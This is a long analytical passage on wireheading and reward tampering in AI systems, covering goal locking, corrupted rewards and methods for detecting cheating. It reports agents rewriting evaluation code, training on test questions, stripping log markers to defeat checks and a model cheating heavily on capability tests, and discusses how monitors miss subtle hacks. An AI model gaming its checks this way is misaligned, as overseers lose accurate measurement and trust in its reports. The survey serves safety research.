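The constraint is also hard to satisfy because the two probabilities must match exactly in every state that an action might lead to. A realistic agent would presumably assign a tiny probability to its sensor failing after any action, including doing nothing. The constraint might then forbid every action, but Everitt and Hutter assume that at least one is allowed. They ask whether it would be enough for the probabilities to match on average or approximately. That would make the agent usable, but it might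 also allow a little tampering.

The model covers one action and one reward. Its judge is always right, whereas in Armstrong's example a machine tricks the tester into pressing a button. The designers could count such a trick as a distortion of the signal, and the constraint might then rule it out. But they would have to be sure that nobody had fooled the judges in the states they used to set the prior.

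Everitt and colleagues find similar problems in a wider class of agents that learn the intended reward function directly from users. Under their assumptions, such an agent would have an incentive to influence what users tell it only to make the information more useful. This is much better than an incentive to raise its score, but it could still lead the agent to interrogate people forcefully. The designers must also specify how the information relates to what users want, including when the agent has tampered with it, and the agent can't learn this relationship from the data.

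Value reinforcement learning is therefore strong evidence that designers don't need to define wireheading. It is weaker evidence that they don't need to specify what they want, because the prior partly specifies the goal. The prior seems much easier to write than a complete specification, but nobody has shown how good it needs to be.

### Whether trained systems seek reward at all

All these designs start with an agent that explicitly maximises something. Developers usually train a neural network with rewards instead, and it is unclear whether the trained network will try to get reward.

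Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably interfere with how its reward is delivered. They imagine a box that displays a number showing how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the theory that its reward is the number on the box and the theory that its reward is the number the camera sees. A capable agent could test them by putting a piece of paper with a "1" on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up, the agent learns that only the camera matters, which gives it a reason to take control of the camera and stop anyone from interfering.

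The argument assumes that the agent plans rationally under uncertainty, has no strong bias towards the theory its designers prefer, and expects to lose little by running the experiment. These assumptions are plausible for an agent that chooses its actions by predicting reward, but less so for a network that doesn't model its reward.

Alex Turner takes the opposite view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), a forum post. He argues that reward in training mainly strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a trainer presses a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot is attending to the rubbish when it gets the reward, so training strengthens its habits of finding and moving rubbish. The robot may later learn that the button exists, but it has no habit of seeking button presses. It might even avoid pressing the button, since that would change what it cares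 about.

This argument is quite persuasive for trained networks, as long as training never rewards tampering. If the robot presses the button by accident during training, the reward will strengthen button-pressing as well. The argument doesn't apply to AIXI or to Ring and Orseau's agents, which calculate expected reward each time they choose an action.

Both sides of the disagreement could explain why Africa and Ting's self-grading models learned to give themselves high grades. Cohen and colleagues could say that the models found the real source of reward, while Turner could say that the models sometimes gave themselves high grades anyway and training reinforced this behavior. A better test would be whether a model tampers in a new way that training never rewarded.

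If Turner is right, many trained systems are less likely to wirehead than theories about reward maximisers suggest. But the designs would also offer less assurance, because training a network on a carefully designed objective doesn't guarantee that the network will adopt it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they deal only with the objective used in training, not with what a trained model learns to pursue.

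### What the designers still have to supply

Even an agent that fully adopts its objective needs something from its designers, and the requirement varies a lot between designs.

| Design | What designers still have to specify |
|---|---|
| Knowledge-seeking agent | Some reason to do useful work |
| Omohundro's and Dewey's agents | A utility function that refers to the intended result and not to a counter or a sensor reading |
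| Hibbard's model-based utility function | How to find the intended result in a model that the agent has yet to learn |
| Planning with the current reward function | A good reward function or a reliable way to correct it, and separate protection for its inputs |
| Belief-based rewards | How to interpret the agent's beliefs |
| Value reinforcement learning | A suitable prior over utility functions, and some states where the reward signal is known to be honest |

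Value reinforcement learning probably needs the least detailed description of the goal. For the hospital program, engineers could begin with a few wards where doctors examine every patient and the program can't touch the records. They wouldn't need to list the ways it might falsify a recovery. But the doctors would still have to decide whether a patient who goes home well and relapses a month later counts as recovered.

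## Locking a machine's goals and what that costs its generality

Doctors might change their definition of recovery as medicine advances. But an engineer worried about wireheading might not want the machine's definition to change at all, because a machine that can't edit its goal can't swap it for an easier one. The objection is that a lock strict enough to prevent that swap would also stop the machine from being generally intelligent.

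Heinisch points out in *Universal agents and utility functions* that the memory holding a machine's utility function could change by accident, because programmers are correcting a mistake, or because the machine is trying to wirehead. An engineer wants a lock that allows the correction and prevents the other two changes.

### An infinite penalty for changing the goal

In the online discussion of the utility-gap definition, a reader proposed a simple lock in which the machine would assign infinite negative utility to any act that changed its utility function or the penalty itself. The machine could still make changes by certain approved routes, but the reader admitted they didn't know how to specify those routes.

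The definition's author doubted that anyone could list every sequence of acts that would change the machine's utility function. In cryptography, she said, there is almost always a side route that the developers missed, and the attackers there are only human. She also thought that every part of the machine should be open to change. If it learned that Newton's physics was wrong and adopted quantum mechanics, it would have to rewrite its utility function, or the function would no longer make sense.

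The penalty has a problem with arithmetic as well. Suppose an act has a probability p of changing the utility function and otherwise leads to a result worth u. Its expected utility is

EU = p · (−∞) + (1 − p) · u = −∞

for any p above zero. A realistic machine can never completely rule out a memory fault, so every act would score −∞, including doing nothing, and it would have no basis for choosing between them.

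Heinisch suggests handling infinite utilities with a number system in which infinite quantities can still be multiplied and compared. If the penalty is an infinite number N, a one-in-a-billion risk carries an expected penalty of N/10⁹, which is infinite but much less than the N/2 for a 50% risk. The machine can then rank its acts, but it does so by the risk to its utility function and considers its real work only to break exact ties, so a hospital program built this way would neglect every patient if that made its memory slightly safer.

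The engineer also has to decide whether the penalty applies when someone else makes the change. If it does, the machine has an overwhelming reason to keep engineers away from its code. If it doesn't, the machine can get someone else to make the change, as with Welch's second machine.

### When the old goal stops making sense

The point about physics is probably the most serious, because it would apply even if the lock were perfectly secure. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of a machine that has to keep a region of space at a particular temperature, which its designers defined by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts a quantum model that contains no reference to atoms, its utility function can't score anything in the new model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

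A goal that refers to the world may need translating whenever the machine learns something fundamental. The machine could avoid this by never changing its ontology, but then it wouldn't be very powerful. Designers could instead define the goal entirely by what the machine's sensors report, since the possible reports stay the same whatever the machine believes about the world. But then the machine would have a reason to wirehead by using a delusion box to control those reports.

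De Blanc proposes a way to do the translation. For each state s in the new model, a map φ gives the probability φ(r | s) that it corresponds to state r in the old one. The utility of the new state is then

U₁(s) = Σ φ(r | s) · U₀(r)

where U₀ is the old utility function and the sum runs over all the old states.

To find a good φ, de Blanc also uses a map ψ in the other direction and looks for the pair that lets each model imitate the other most closely. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there, and translating the result back should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. In symbols, for every action x,

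ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the probabilities that action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models. A₀ and A₁ contain the probabilities of each observation in each state of those models. The same conditions apply with the models swapped. A computer search adjusts both maps to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tested this on a machine that believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can move left or right, and it sees only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best map from ten searches. The last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc doesn't consider, standing on the third square of the four-square corridor.

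| New square | Matching old square | Utility if the goal was old square 4 | Utility if the goal was old square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The result for the original goal is what most people would expect. For the other goal, the middle square gets half marks, although nobody chose that score. If the designers had meant "one step from the right end", the middle square should get no marks.

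De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and takes too much computation for large ones. Replacing a model based on atoms with one based on quantum mechanics is also a much bigger change than adding a square to a corridor.

But de Blanc also suggests that designers could translate the utility function into a family of models before turning the machine on. The machine could then move between these models without editing its goal. This is a good reply to the claim that every part must be open to change, because designers could fix both the goal and the method of translating it. A generally intelligent machine, however, may come up with a model outside the family.

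Everyday concepts can change too, and the machine itself may be the cause. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that "helpfulness" becomes a different concept once the world is full of AI-generated misinformation, and distinguishes this from the kind of change that developers can correct by retraining on new data. That distinction may be too strong, since people often agree quickly on how to apply an old word to a new situation. But somebody still has to decide, and a locked goal can't be updated to reflect the decision.

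### Repairs and self-serving edits

Suppose the hospital program treats "recovered" as a single category, then learns that 30 out of 100 patients who went home without symptoms still carry an infection that will return. The program could now count only the other 70 as recovered, or it could count all 100. The old definition doesn't settle which, because nobody had made that distinction when they wrote it.

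A strict ban on changing the goal would stop the program from adopting the stricter definition, even if the doctors wanted it to. But if the program may translate its goal freely, it can choose the interpretation that earns more points each time a category splits, and each choice will look like a reasonable update. Yampolskiy warns that a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose, either to disable part of its reward mechanism or to wirehead indirectly.

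Letting the machine judge edits to its own goals doesn't help much. Heinisch considers an offer called the Simpleton Gambit, which gives an agent maximum utility forever if it agrees to become a simpleton that always takes the same action. An agent always accepts if it scores the future with the utility function it will end up with. If it scores each step with the function it will have at that step, it accepts when the future gain is large enough. A commenter proposed an agent that scores everything with its current function while predicting how a new function would change its behavior, and this agent refuses.

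The commenter's agent would also refuse many repairs, much as the agent in the game of rocks and diamonds avoided its user to escape correction. The agents that accept the gambit would accept a repair only if it made a high score easier to get. None of these agents has information about whether the designers wanted the edit.

### Hidden, hard-wired and resetting reward functions

Engineers could instead put the reward function out of reach by hiding it, encrypting it or building it into the hardware. This worked for Eurisko, but Yampolskiy gives three reasons why it may backfire in a superintelligent system:

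- A machine without access to its reward function may be less capable than one with access.
- It is likely to break through the security or get access through a third party.
- If it realizes that its designers limited its access on purpose, it may try to influence them by any means necessary.

Only the first reason concerns generality, and Yampolskiy gives no example of a task that requires such access. An ontological crisis is probably the best candidate, but engineers could make the necessary change themselves. The other two reasons concern security and assume that the machine wants to get at its reward function. This is plausible for a machine that maximises its reward signal, but less so for Omohundro's chess machine, which would want access mainly to protect its goal.

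There is some evidence that hiding the scoring helps. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that modifies its own code. In one experiment, the researchers scored each version on how well it avoided made-up tool use. The agent gamed the score more often when it could see the checking functions. But one version scored highly by removing the log markers that showed when it had used a tool. The checking functions relied on those markers, so the agent defeated the check without changing the functions themselves.

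Engineers could also allow temporary edits and restore the original reward function after a short time. Yampolskiy objects that the machine could make one temporary edit after another. If the function resets every 1,000 steps and a new edit takes one step, the edited version is in effect 99.9% of the time. Resetting partly protects against accidental errors, because the machine regularly returns to judging by its original function. However, it also erases repairs. A machine that had translated its temperature goal into quantum terms would keep going back to the version about atoms.

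Yampolskiy expects a built-in "revulsion" to wireheading, which Omohundro discussed, to have much the same shortcomings as hiding the reward function. The writer who proposed the utility-gap definition thought evolution had given people something similar, since most of them find the idea of electrodes in the brain "icky". But evolution made an enormous number of mistakes along the way, and the builders of a very powerful machine can't safely do the same.

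Yampolskiy also reviews Armstrong's idea of utility indifference, which adjusts the reward function so that the machine neither gains nor loses if its goals change. This is more promising for repairs because the machine has no incentive to resist them. Yampolskiy expects that indirect acts and third parties could still bypass it.

### How one remedy can worsen another risk

A machine with a locked goal can still behave differently if it starts to interpret the goal differently. Herd, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, distinguish four ways in which a machine's effective goals can change:

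- Motivation drift: its preferences change as it learns, as when a person learns to like mushrooms.
- Representation drift: its categories change, as when someone decides that cows are pets and should get the same protection.
- Motivation hacking: it deliberately edits its motivations so that they are easier to satisfy.
- Representation hacking: it deliberately changes its picture of the world so that its goals seem fulfilled. For example, a machine that values fluffy bunnies might simulate some instead of looking after real ones.

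Hard-wiring a machine's goals prevents motivation drift but makes representation drift more dangerous, because the machine's understanding of the world keeps changing while its goals stay fixed. A machine whose goal is to make people happy might begin by doing so in ordinary ways and later conclude that forcing heroin on them would achieve the goal better.

Herd and colleagues think people are partly protected from this because their goals spread by association. Someone who helps the poor for religious reasons may come to value helping for its own sake, and keep doing it after losing their faith. But the same flexibility causes motivation drift. It also makes representation hacking harder to avoid, since someone who values real bunnies can come to value simulated ones.

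Judging every plan by present goals can prevent motivation hacking, but it requires fully predicting each plan's outcome, which takes much more computation than relying on a learned sense of what has worked before. For this reason, people seem to make full predictions for only some of their decisions. A machine that had to make a full prediction before following each line of thought might be too slow to be useful. Herd and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the machine uses quick learned estimates to choose its thoughts and full predictions to choose its actions.

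| Remedy | Risk it reduces | What it worsens or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-wired goals | Motivation drift | Representation drift |
| Goals that spread by association | Representation drift | Motivation drift and both kinds of hacking |
| Scoring full predictions by present goals | Motivation hacking | Speed |
| Defining goals so that simulations can't satisfy them | Representation hacking | The goals become even harder to specify |

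Herd and colleagues make a better argument than Yampolskiy that locking a machine's goals would make it less capable, because they identify what the machine would lose. But their argument relies heavily on a comparison with human psychology, and they acknowledge that their analysis doesn't support a firm conclusion. If their compromise works, the machine might also lose fairly little speed.

### General intelligence without access to the reward function

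People show that general intelligence doesn't require access to one's own reward function. Yampolskiy notes that, throughout their evolution, people have had no direct access to the workings of their brains or their DNA. They choose their goals at the level of ideas, so someone can take up medicine or chess without changing the circuits that make sugar taste good. Yampolskiy suggests that choosing goals this way may explain why people adapt so well to new situations.

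This is strong evidence that a mind can be general without being able to edit its reward circuits. But it doesn't show that locking the circuits prevents wireheading, since people take heroin without editing theirs. The circuits probably keep working when beliefs change partly because they respond to sensations such as sweetness, which don't depend on any theory of chemistry. De Blanc rejected goals based on sensations for machines because they invite manipulation.

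Language models are a second counterexample. The code that scores a model during training normally runs outside the model, which can't edit it, yet today's models are capable across a very wide range of tasks. In Africa and Ting's experiment, controlling the reward didn't help the models learn and sometimes hindered them. When the reward was the grade each model gave itself, Llama mostly abandoned the tasks, while Mistral still got about 75% of its arithmetic right but also inflated its grades. Africa and Ting caution that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades don't affect the reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy them.

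Locking a language model's reward function stops the model from changing it, but developers can still rewrite the scoring code and retrain the model if a concept changes. So a machine can be general without being able to change its reward function, as long as people understand the new concepts and update the code. This is harder if the machine revises its concepts faster than people can follow, or if it helps train its own successors.

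### Machines that train other machines

AI systems already do some of this training. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a base language model, a benchmark to improve it on, and ten hours with one powerful processor. The agents could choose their methods, but they were not allowed to train on the test questions, substitute another model or change the evaluation code. The best agent's models averaged 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the developers' trained versions.

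Later results suggest that agents can now do this kind of work reliably. In the 1,338 runs that *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) analyses, agents completed the whole training process and improved the base models' scores on all seven benchmarks. One run raised the score on a set of school mathematics problems from 10% to 65% in four hours. Agents don't need to change the scoring code to do this, so locking it seems to limit them very little.

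The lock also provides only partial protection. In early trials with simpler instructions, an agent had rewritten the evaluation code to inflate its scores. Rank and colleagues then tightened the instructions and used a language model to look for cheating, which still flagged 23 cases of contamination, where test questions or material derived from them had got into the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the best-scoring agent, accounted for 12 of these in 84 runs, although the language model checking for cheating may have made some mistakes. Training on the test questions leaves the evaluation code intact, but the score no longer measures what it was meant to.

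A fixed evaluator may be a bigger handicap in a long process of self-improvement. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) points out that some tasks have no benchmark, and that agents may exhaust or exploit existing ones. The system it describes therefore lets the evaluators improve alongside the agents. It freezes one evaluator for a period and uses it to grade every agent. At the end of the period, a rival can replace that evaluator only by scoring better on a separate set of examples whose correct answers are known. After a replacement, the system discards the grades that depended on the old evaluator.

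On a set of difficult programming tasks, the best agent from this system passed 82.1%, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluation. Part of the gain may come from the code reviewer that this system added to the tests as an extra evaluator. In paper writing, automated reviewers accepted 38.8% of this system's papers and 21.8% of those from the search with fixed evaluation, at a similar cost. One of the four reviewers came from this system itself, but the other three also preferred its papers.

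This is close to the "approved routes" that the reader wanted to combine with an infinite penalty. The standard can change, but only if the change passes a test that the agents can't edit. The engineers lock only the test, which seems to give up much less generality than banning all changes to the standard.

The test still has to work for cases that its designers didn't foresee. A reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers at 1.42 to 1.91 times the rate of human ones. Iacob and colleagues reduced this bias in their own system by rewarding new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, though this made the reviewers somewhat less accurate. But they first had to notice the problem and decide that a fair reviewer would accept both kinds of paper at similar rates. For the hospital program, the test would need doctors' verdicts on patients who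 carry the infection without symptoms, and the doctors can't give those verdicts until they know that such patients exist.

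## How wireheading could be detected

Suppose a hospital program's records show that 95% of patients recovered. The program may have treated them well, or it may have edited the records, and the number would be the same either way. To find out which, the designers need information about the patients' health that doesn't come from the program's records, such as a doctor's examination of some of the patients.

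Real AI agents present the same problem. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) describes two runs in which an agent got full marks on a test that required matching up telecom records. In one run the agent worked out the matches from the data it was given, and in the other it found the answers online and copied them.

Part of the objection to "don't wirehead yourself" is that nobody can reliably detect breaches, so training can't enforce the rule. How true this is depends on what information the designers can get besides the reward.

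### Learning from a corrupted reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, put the difficulty in mathematical form. Each state of the world s has a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1, but the agent sees only

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

Here Cₛ is the function that turns the true reward in state s into the reward the agent observes. Where the reward signal is accurate, Cₛ leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so Cₛ turns every true reward there into 1.

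"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" judges an agent by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows exactly how its world works. The paper's "no free lunch" theorem shows that if any pattern of true rewards and any kind of corruption is possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, every true reward r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same in both. If it earns 90 points of true reward over 100 steps in one world, it earns 10 in the other. Even if the robot suspects the shower and bakes cakes instead, it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is the false one.

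Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is not surprising, because the theorem allows the observed reward to have no connection with the true one. They then make the problem much easier by assuming that the designers guarantee some states are free of corruption, and that at most q of the remaining "risky" states are corrupt. They also assume that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. In some worlds that meet these assumptions, the agent still does almost as badly as possible. For example, with ten risky states, two of them corrupt, it can settle permanently in a state with a true reward of 0.1 when another state would have given it 1.

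An agent can wirehead even if it wants only the true reward and treats the observed reward as evidence of it. Value reinforcement learning also treats reward as evidence, so it may have the same problem. Having a few states where the observed reward is accurate helps only if what the agent learns there applies to the other states.

The agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it has no other evidence that could show a high reward to be corrupt. "Decoupled" feedback solves this problem by letting an agent in one state learn the value of another. For example, a supervisor could assess situations the agent isn't in, or the agent could learn what people value from news reports and novels.

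Suppose there are two states and at most one is corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a reward of 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, but not both, so three of the four possible combinations of true rewards remain open. An agent with decoupled feedback gets a report from each state on the rewards of both. If both reports give 0 for the first state and 1 for the second, they must be right, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

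More generally, the agent can learn every true reward if it can observe each state either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. With more than 2q reports, a majority vote gives the right answer because at most q of them are wrong. If at most two of a hospital's wards have faulty terminals, reports from five wards on the same patient are enough.

This can solve the problem, but it assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is and affects only a few places. That assumption is reasonable for faulty sensors, but less so for a supervisor with a consistent bias or a machine that can edit a database on which all five reports rely. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one where every state is corrupt in a consistent way. They also warn that an agent that learns from stories might find a state where it hears only stories about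 its own greatness.

One proposed remedy for cases where detection fails is to make the agent choose partly at random. If 100 states seem excellent and five of them are corrupt, an agent that picks one of the 100 at random has only a 5% chance of picking a corrupt one. An agent that looks for the highest reading may go straight to a corrupt state.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Designers might prefer to catch wireheading before it happens, by inspecting the machine's program. Rice's theorem (1953) limits this approach, because it shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether what that program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

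No checker can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will wirehead. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P in isolation and then, if P finishes, overwrites its own reward counter. The new program would wirehead exactly when P finishes, so we could use the checker to determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

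But the theorem doesn't rule out verifying particular machines. It also rules out a perfect general test for programs that add correctly, and engineers still build reliable calculators by writing programs simple enough to verify. A checker can also be allowed to answer "don't know", and a cautious engineer can reject any machine that gets this answer. The engineer will then reject some safe machines, probably including many of the most capable ones, because complicated programs are harder to verify.

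Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem only in passing, as one reason he thinks no agent can perfectly predict the future of the universe. The theorem supports that view, but it doesn't establish how often an imperfect checker will be wrong.

Rice's theorem also takes the property being checked as given. Armstrong's tester and inspector can face machines with identical programs, only one of which is wireheading. A checker that reads only the program could not tell which one it is, even if Rice's theorem did not apply.

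Engineers can make more progress by inspecting the test than by inspecting the machine. Zheng and colleagues built a tool that reads a test's files and traces the routes by which an agent could influence its own score. Over five attempts at each of three sets of tests, it found between 77% and 100% of the complete routes that agents were known to have used. It missed one because the route ran through the software that managed the test environment, and the test's own files contained no reference to that software. The tool also can't show which agents have used a route, since an honest agent may ignore every loophole in a test.

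### Comparing behavior with a profile

An engineer could check for wireheading by comparing a machine's behavior with its normal behavior. For the hospital program, the engineer would record how it acts while doctors are examining every patient, then look for changes after the doctors stop examining every patient. If the program used to correct 40 records a day and now corrects 400, someone should look at the corrections.

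Engineers can look for wireheading without defining it by comparing a machine's behavior with an earlier profile. But a profile only detects change, and a machine can change for good reasons. If a program that schedules antibiotics reports that its patients' recovery rate has jumped from 80% to 92%, it may have started inventing recoveries or may have found a better schedule. A generally intelligent machine will probably find many unexpected improvements, so a profile is better for finding changes to investigate than for deciding whether they are wireheading. It may also miss a machine that was already wireheading when the profile was made, or one that drifts into it slowly.

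Other machines could help detect wireheading. Yampolskiy doubts that external rules and regulations will work well on intelligent machines, but he thinks a network of connected minds might regulate its own members. A mind that doesn't receive the extra reward could detect wireheading in the others and correct it. This depends on the minds having separate rewards. If they all earn points from the same hospital records, for example, they all gain from a false entry.

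### Worlds with a hidden true score

Researchers can measure tampering directly in a simulated world, because they can keep a true score that the agent can't alter. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) is a platform designed for this. In one task, an agent moves around a three-dimensional world collecting apples. The simulator stores the reward as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads it from there instead of receiving it directly.

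In the simulation, the agent reads its reward from the positions of two blocks, which it can push like any other object. Pushing one block corrupts the reading only until the next update, while pushing the other corrupts every later reading too. The simulator calculates the true reward separately, so experimenters can see how much of the agent's apparent success came from collecting apples and how much from moving blocks.

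The blocks can stand for any source of feedback, including a person. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its user addicted to games because the user's preferences then become easier to predict and satisfy. They meant the platform as a first test for new designs before real-world use, and left extensive experiments for later.

A design that fails such a test should worry its builders. Passing is weaker evidence, because the agent may not have discovered what the blocks do. The test also requires the programmers to write down the true reward. They can do this for apples, but designers usually can't do it for the goals they care about, which is why the problem arose.

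Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment applied much the same method to language models, using an external score in place of the true reward. The gap between that score and the grade a model gives itself is a rough indicator of wireheading.

An alarm set to go off when a model's grade for itself exceeded its actual score by 0.5 would have flagged models that were merely overconfident about their summaries and missed models that were inflating their grades on film reviews. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the gap between grade and score was close to zero or negative on film reviews and arithmetic, so comparing the two probably works best on tasks with a clear right answer.

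### Reading the transcripts

Developers of language models rely mostly on transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did during a task. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, advises evaluators to review transcripts for cheating. People can read only a small share of them, so another language model often screens them first. How well this works varies widely between studies.

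A language model judge can detect reward hacking very well on short programming problems. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a test of reward hacking, a GPT-5 judge wrongly reported cheating once on the unambiguous problems and missed no cheating that the researchers knew of. Many judges made mistakes on a problem with an incorrect test case, where what counted as cheating was debatable. The researchers expected larger programs with more complicated goals to be much harder to judge.

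*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes a harder test with 517 transcripts of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the transcripts, which cover 54 kinds of reward hacking. Three software engineers checked them and rejected about a fifth of the candidates. The best detector, GPT-5.2, scored 45% when given transcripts one at a time and 63% when given several to compare.

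These scores average two F1 scores, one for spotting hacks and one for spotting honest work, so they are not the share of hacks caught. Each F1 score combines how many of the cases the detector finds with how often it is right when it claims to have found one. A detector that gave the same answer for all 517 transcripts would score about 33%, so 45% is a weak result.

Comparing transcripts improved detection, which supports the idea of a profile. The models also identified the type of hack better when more transcripts in a group were honest, presumably because they had more examples of normal work for comparison. They were fairly good at detecting mechanical hacks, such as altering a test, but much worse when detection depended on understanding what the user wanted. They often excused a hack because the user in the transcript had accepted the result. The transcripts were artificial and were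 written under instructions to make the hacks hard to spot, so ordinary cheating may be easier to catch.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has published a collection with 103 natural examples of reward hacking. It found them by looking for unusually high scores, searching for words such as "exploit" and "hack", and using a language model to classify some transcripts. A person then reviewed every example. When the best monitors were set to wrongly flag 5% of honest runs, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. Monitors can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this did little to help them catch reward hacking.

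A monitor that catches 85% of cheating can still raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of 10,000 runs involve cheating and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, it flags 85 cheating runs and 495 honest ones. Someone has to review all 580, and only about one in seven involves cheating. The 80% to 90% detection rate may also be an overestimate, because the 103 examples in the collection are all cases that somebody found, and the best-hidden cheating is probably missing.

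Comparing the results of two detection methods gives a rough estimate of how many cases both missed. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) compares a search for high scores with a language-model monitor on one set of runs. Both methods found the same two cases, the monitor found two more, and the search found one more, for a total of five. The search therefore found three cases, including half of the monitor's four. If it also found half of all the cases, there were about six, so both methods missed roughly one. With such small numbers this is only an illustration, and the estimate will be too low if the same cases are hard for both methods to find.

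Zheng and colleagues got much worse results when they had a language model judge 40 runs from only the task, the transcript and the final score. Its judgments were right 36% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. It missed 65% of the cheating and accused 62.5% of the honest runs. This suggests that many of the cheating runs in the sample looked honest and many of the honest ones looked like cheating.

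The same researchers did much better with records kept by the test software, such as which files went into the scoring and where the reward came from. Unlike a transcript, which shows what an agent tried to do, these records show whether the attempt affected the score. Their system reached a verdict on 126 of 144 runs and was right about 96% of the time, or about 84% if its 18 abstentions count as failures. It never certified a cheating run as clean. The two tests used different samples, and the cheating runs in the second were replays of known exploits, so the difference in accuracy would probably be smaller in ordinary use. The results are still good evidence that adding a second source of information helps more than analyzing the transcript more cleverly.

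Even complete records of an agent's actions aren't always enough to detect wireheading. One agent had to write a program that made a simulated robot walk, jump and run. Its program altered the checker's model of the robot so that almost any movement would pass. The agent had only written the file it was asked to write, so its recorded actions broke no boundary. Zheng and colleagues used language models to compare the file's contents with the task's purpose. That worked here because the task had a clear purpose and the trick was blatant.

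### Three time horizons for one model

Mistakes in detection affect estimates of a model's abilities as well as the verdict on a single run. METR (2026) found this in June 2026 when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model attempted over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

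METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested in the same way. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed, so its definition covers gaming as well as tampering. In one case, the model extracted hidden code that contained details of the expected answer. The estimate depends heavily on what happens to these runs:

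| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | About 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its runs are the same in every row. Each way of counting cheating runs has a fault. Counting them as failures may underrate the model, since it might have managed the tasks honestly if it had tried. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative. METR doesn't regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

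The estimate under the usual rule also depends on how accurately METR detected cheating. Cheating it missed counts as success and raises the estimate, while honest runs it wrongly flagged lower the estimate. METR doesn't explain in the post how it identified the cheating. It may have used methods like those behind its 2025 collection, for which people reviewed each suspicious run.

### Training against an imperfect detector

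The objection assumes that training can enforce a rule only if detection is reliable. That is too strong. Suppose cheating earns an extra reward g when nobody notices and costs the same amount when somebody does. If a monitor catches 85% of cheating, the average result of cheating is

0.15g − 0.85g = −0.7g

A model trained this way should learn to cheat less, even though the monitor misses about one case in seven.

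But this treats all cheating as equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that 85% of a model's cheating is of an obvious kind that the monitor always catches, and 15% is of a subtle kind that it always misses. Training removes the obvious kind and rewards the subtle kind, so the monitor goes from catching 85% of the cheating to catching none. Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors handled some kinds of hack far better than others, which suggests that real monitors are closer to this case.

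Random checks by someone outside the system don't have this weakness. If doctors examine a random 5% of patients, the chance that they see a particular patient doesn't depend on how cleverly the program falsified the record. If the program falsifies the records of 50 patients, there is about a 92% chance that the doctors will examine at least one of them. Random checks answer the objection well for hospitals, cold stores and other places where somebody can go and look, but much less well for tutoring or summaries, where the examiners may not agree on what they are looking for.

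As models improve, it also becomes harder to know what it means when a monitor finds no cheating. METR considered it fairly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous behavior. If a later model showed much less cheating, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to hide it. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this by testing a model before its release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

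## Telling a language model in plain words not to cheat

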